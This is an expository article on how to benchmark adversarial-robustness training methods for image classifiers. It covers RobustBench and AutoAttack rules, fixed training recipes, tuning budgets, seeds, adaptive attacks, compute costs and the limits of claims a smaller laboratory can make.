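Croce and colleagues standardise how robustness is tested. Their 2021 rules set the perturbation limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The team runs AutoAttack itself instead of relying on submitters' scores. Every entry needs a public paper and saved weights, though the team may temporarily list a network without weights as "unverified".

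The rules let submitters choose their own architecture, training data, computation and tuning. In 2021, the top two CIFAR-10 entries were WRN-70-16 networks trained with extra data, and the third was a WRN-106-16 trained with synthetic images. Only 1.9 points separated first from third, so differences in data or network size could easily account for the order.

Ranking models this way suits someone who needs a robust network or a target for a new attack, because they care how well the released weights resist attack and can ignore how the team produced them. Independent testing also corrects the inflated scores in many original papers. The leaderboard lists each network's architecture and marks those trained with extra data, and Croce and colleagues warn that such factors strongly influence performance.

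Pan and Yao object that these differences make it impossible to tell a better training algorithm from a larger network or a longer run. Readers have some reason to treat the ranking as a comparison of methods, because Croce and colleagues wrote that their goal was "to clearly identify the most successful ideas in training robust models". The leaderboard can show that a combination of method, data and network works well, but it cannot separate their contributions. Filtering the entries helps only partly. In 2021, the extra-data column had a cross beside the WRN-106-16, even though, according to a note, its training included synthetic images.

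*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) separately argues that, at 8/255, AutoAttack changes images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This criticises the threat model, and training methods would still be hard to compare under a more realistic one. AutoAttack is also not designed to evade detectors, and in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence.

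### What a fixed recipe can settle

Training every method with the same settings removes many confounds with little extra effort. It also lets later teams reuse earlier baselines, as long as they copy those settings exactly.

For CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues recommend batches of 128, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a weight decay of 0.0005, eval-mode batch normalisation during the attack, no warm-up and a residual architecture. They also say that label smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2 and a smooth activation function could help. These additions are optional, and most of their own experiments used train-mode batch normalisation. At this weight decay, their PGD-trained WRN-34-10 networks ranged from 51.93% to 53.01% accuracy under AutoAttack, depending on the mode and the optional additions, so two papers could both cite this recipe and still differ by about a percentage point.

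In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with PGD training, TRADES and MART to study how the networks' internal representations respond to small changes in the input. They used the same learning rate (0.1), weight decay (0.0005) and number of epochs (110) as Pang and colleagues, but they used batches of 256 and dropped the learning rate at epochs 55, 75 and 90 instead of 100 and 105.

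This doesn't affect the comparison within their study, because all three methods use the same recipe. But comparing their networks with those of Pang and colleagues could be misleading, because the larger batch alone could lower accuracy under ten-step PGD by more than a percentage point.

A fixed recipe also favours methods that suit it, because researchers who develop every new method on it will keep the ideas that work there and may discard others that need a different weight decay or a longer run. Croce and colleagues describe a similar risk with attacks. Researchers had tested new attacks so often on the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues that some attacks may have become specialised to those networks.

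A comparison that uses one fixed training recipe can show that one method beats another under that recipe. A broader claim needs evidence from other settings or separate tuning for each method.

### Choosing the settings

Carlini and colleagues' checklist for testing defences does not cover training seeds or search effort. A comparison of training methods also needs rules for these.

The team should set aside validation images before training and use them to choose settings and checkpoints, because choosing on the test images inflates the score. If the training data includes generated images, the generator's training data must also exclude the validation images.

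Each method should get the same search budget, and the paper should report the ranges searched and the number of runs, including failed ones. Suppose a team tries $N$ settings and sorts their validation scores from lowest, $v_1$, to highest, $v_N$. Someone who tried only $n$ of these settings, chosen at random, would on average get a best score of

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} v_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

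Pang and colleagues used PGD training on a WRN-34-10 with three weight decays and got accuracies of 46.43%, 48.72% and 52.19% under AutoAttack. If these were validation scores, the best score would average 49.1% after trying one value at random, 51.0% after two and 52.2% after all three. A team that tried all three values for its own method but picked one at random for the baseline would beat the baseline by 3.1 points on average, even if the two methods were identical.

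The tuning budget should include runs from the method's development, since those runs influenced its default settings. If every method gets the same number of runs, slower methods use more computation. Equal GPU-hours are a better budget for a paper that claims to save time, although they let faster methods complete more runs.

Each final setting needs at least three seeds, because scores commonly vary by about 0.2 points between seeds. Listing every run is better than giving only an average, which can hide a collapsed run.

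The comparison should also include several values of the settings most likely to interact with the method, such as weight decay and weight averaging. Weight averaging changed the effect of CutMix from a loss of about a point to a gain of 3. If a new method improves results at only one weight decay, the paper should state that value wherever it claims the gain.

### Testing the trained networks

AutoAttack should be the minimum test, because PGD can miss a loss of robustness. Pang and colleagues tried ending the training attack early on a ResNet-18, using three schedules. Clean accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.0 points. Robust accuracy fell by less than a point under ten-step PGD, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack.

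The test should also include an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one constructed after the defence is fully specified. If the team then changes the defence, it has to reconsider the attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how to build such attacks by reading the defence's paper and code for reasons why it might fail, then designing an attack around them. For a new training objective, a useful start is to attack with a different loss, several step sizes and many random restarts.

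AutoAttack's output can show which results need closer testing. The program warns when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, as happened with a network by Xiao and colleagues. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on that network with 30 restarts instead of one, its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Athalye and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image, counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack fools the network on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another fools it on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but the network classifies only 30 images correctly under both. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack would therefore give 60%, twice the accuracy under the combined attacks.

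Carlini and colleagues also suggest checking that doubling the number of attack steps does not produce more adversarial examples, and plotting attack success against the perturbation limit. With a large enough limit, every attack should succeed.

They stress that a useless defence could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences of the time, including PGD training, did not.

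### Curves, computation and code

Learning curves should show clean and robust accuracy on the validation images throughout training. They reveal whether a method overfits, collapses or is still improving when the run ends. A table of results from either the best checkpoints or the final weights can hide all of these.

The paper should report training time, memory and hardware for each method, along with the total computation used for the hyperparameter search. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether the baseline would have matched the new method if given the same amount of computation.

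Releasing code and trained weights lets other teams check details that the paper omits. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing defences as testing them. Mao and colleagues found faulty batch normalisation in earlier code for certified training. When the code split a large batch into parts to save memory, it computed statistics separately for each part, so the network did not train as it would have on the full batch. Mao and colleagues note that such problems are found only by reading the code carefully, which most researchers have no time to do.

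### What eighteen runs cost

Suppose a laboratory compares two methods at three weight decays with three seeds each, which makes eighteen runs. The values 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.00125 would be sensible, because the usual choice, 0.0005, is in the middle. If the best result comes at either end, the laboratory should extend the range.

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, one run of PGD training with weight averaging took 7,027 seconds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Eighteen such runs would take 35 GPU-hours, not counting evaluation with AutoAttack. If the new method were as fast as LIET, a one-step method, the total would fall to 24 GPU-hours. On TinyImageNet, eighteen runs of PGD training would take 143 hours.

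With three seeds per method, the two methods' averages at the same weight decay would have to differ by about 0.4 points to rule out chance. One method's lead over the other would have to change by about 0.5 points between two weight decays to show that the lead depends on weight decay.

To compare TRADES with PGD training, the laboratory should also vary the TRADES beta and the perturbation limit in PGD training, since both shift the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Testing three values of each would raise the total to 54 runs, or about 105 hours if each run took as long as a PGD training run.

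To use less compute, one can train each method once at each weight decay, then train three new seeds at each method's best value. This takes twelve runs and 23 hours. The final comparison still has three seeds per method, but the single runs at the other weight decays give only a rough idea of the interaction between method and weight decay.

### What a smaller laboratory can claim

A laboratory that cannot afford this can still publish useful results if it limits its claims. One network and one AutoAttack score can support a claim about that network. One run of each of two methods, with the same settings, can support a claim that the methods differ greatly under those settings, but not that they differ by half a percentage point. Neither kind of evidence supports the claim that one method is better in general. The same limits apply to a well-funded laboratory that trains one very large network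 and cannot afford to repeat the run.

The laboratory should also take its baseline from another paper's table only if the code and settings are identical. Mao and colleagues found that papers on certified training often reused published scores because new runs required so much computation, even when the verification programs and their time limits differed.

Joining an existing benchmark is probably the best use of a small budget. Pan and Yao have released their code, settings and three-seed results, so a team could train its own method three times and rerun one baseline to check that its system gives similar scores. This would take about 8 hours at the speed of PGD training. The result would still apply only to the benchmark's recipe.

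Another option is to run the full comparison on a small network. This gives a more reliable answer than a single run on a large one, but the result may not hold for larger networks. CutMix, for example, helped wide networks more than it helped a ResNet-18.

No study described here counts how many recent papers meet these standards. The closest is Pang and colleagues' survey of 21 methods from 2018 to 2020, which does not cover seeds, validation images or search effort. Some papers from 2026 partly meet the standards. Pan and Yao used validation images, three seeds and AutoAttack, but did not tune each method separately. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani trained five networks per method and chose checkpoints on held-out images, but they also used a single recipe for all methods and measured robustness with twenty-step PGD.
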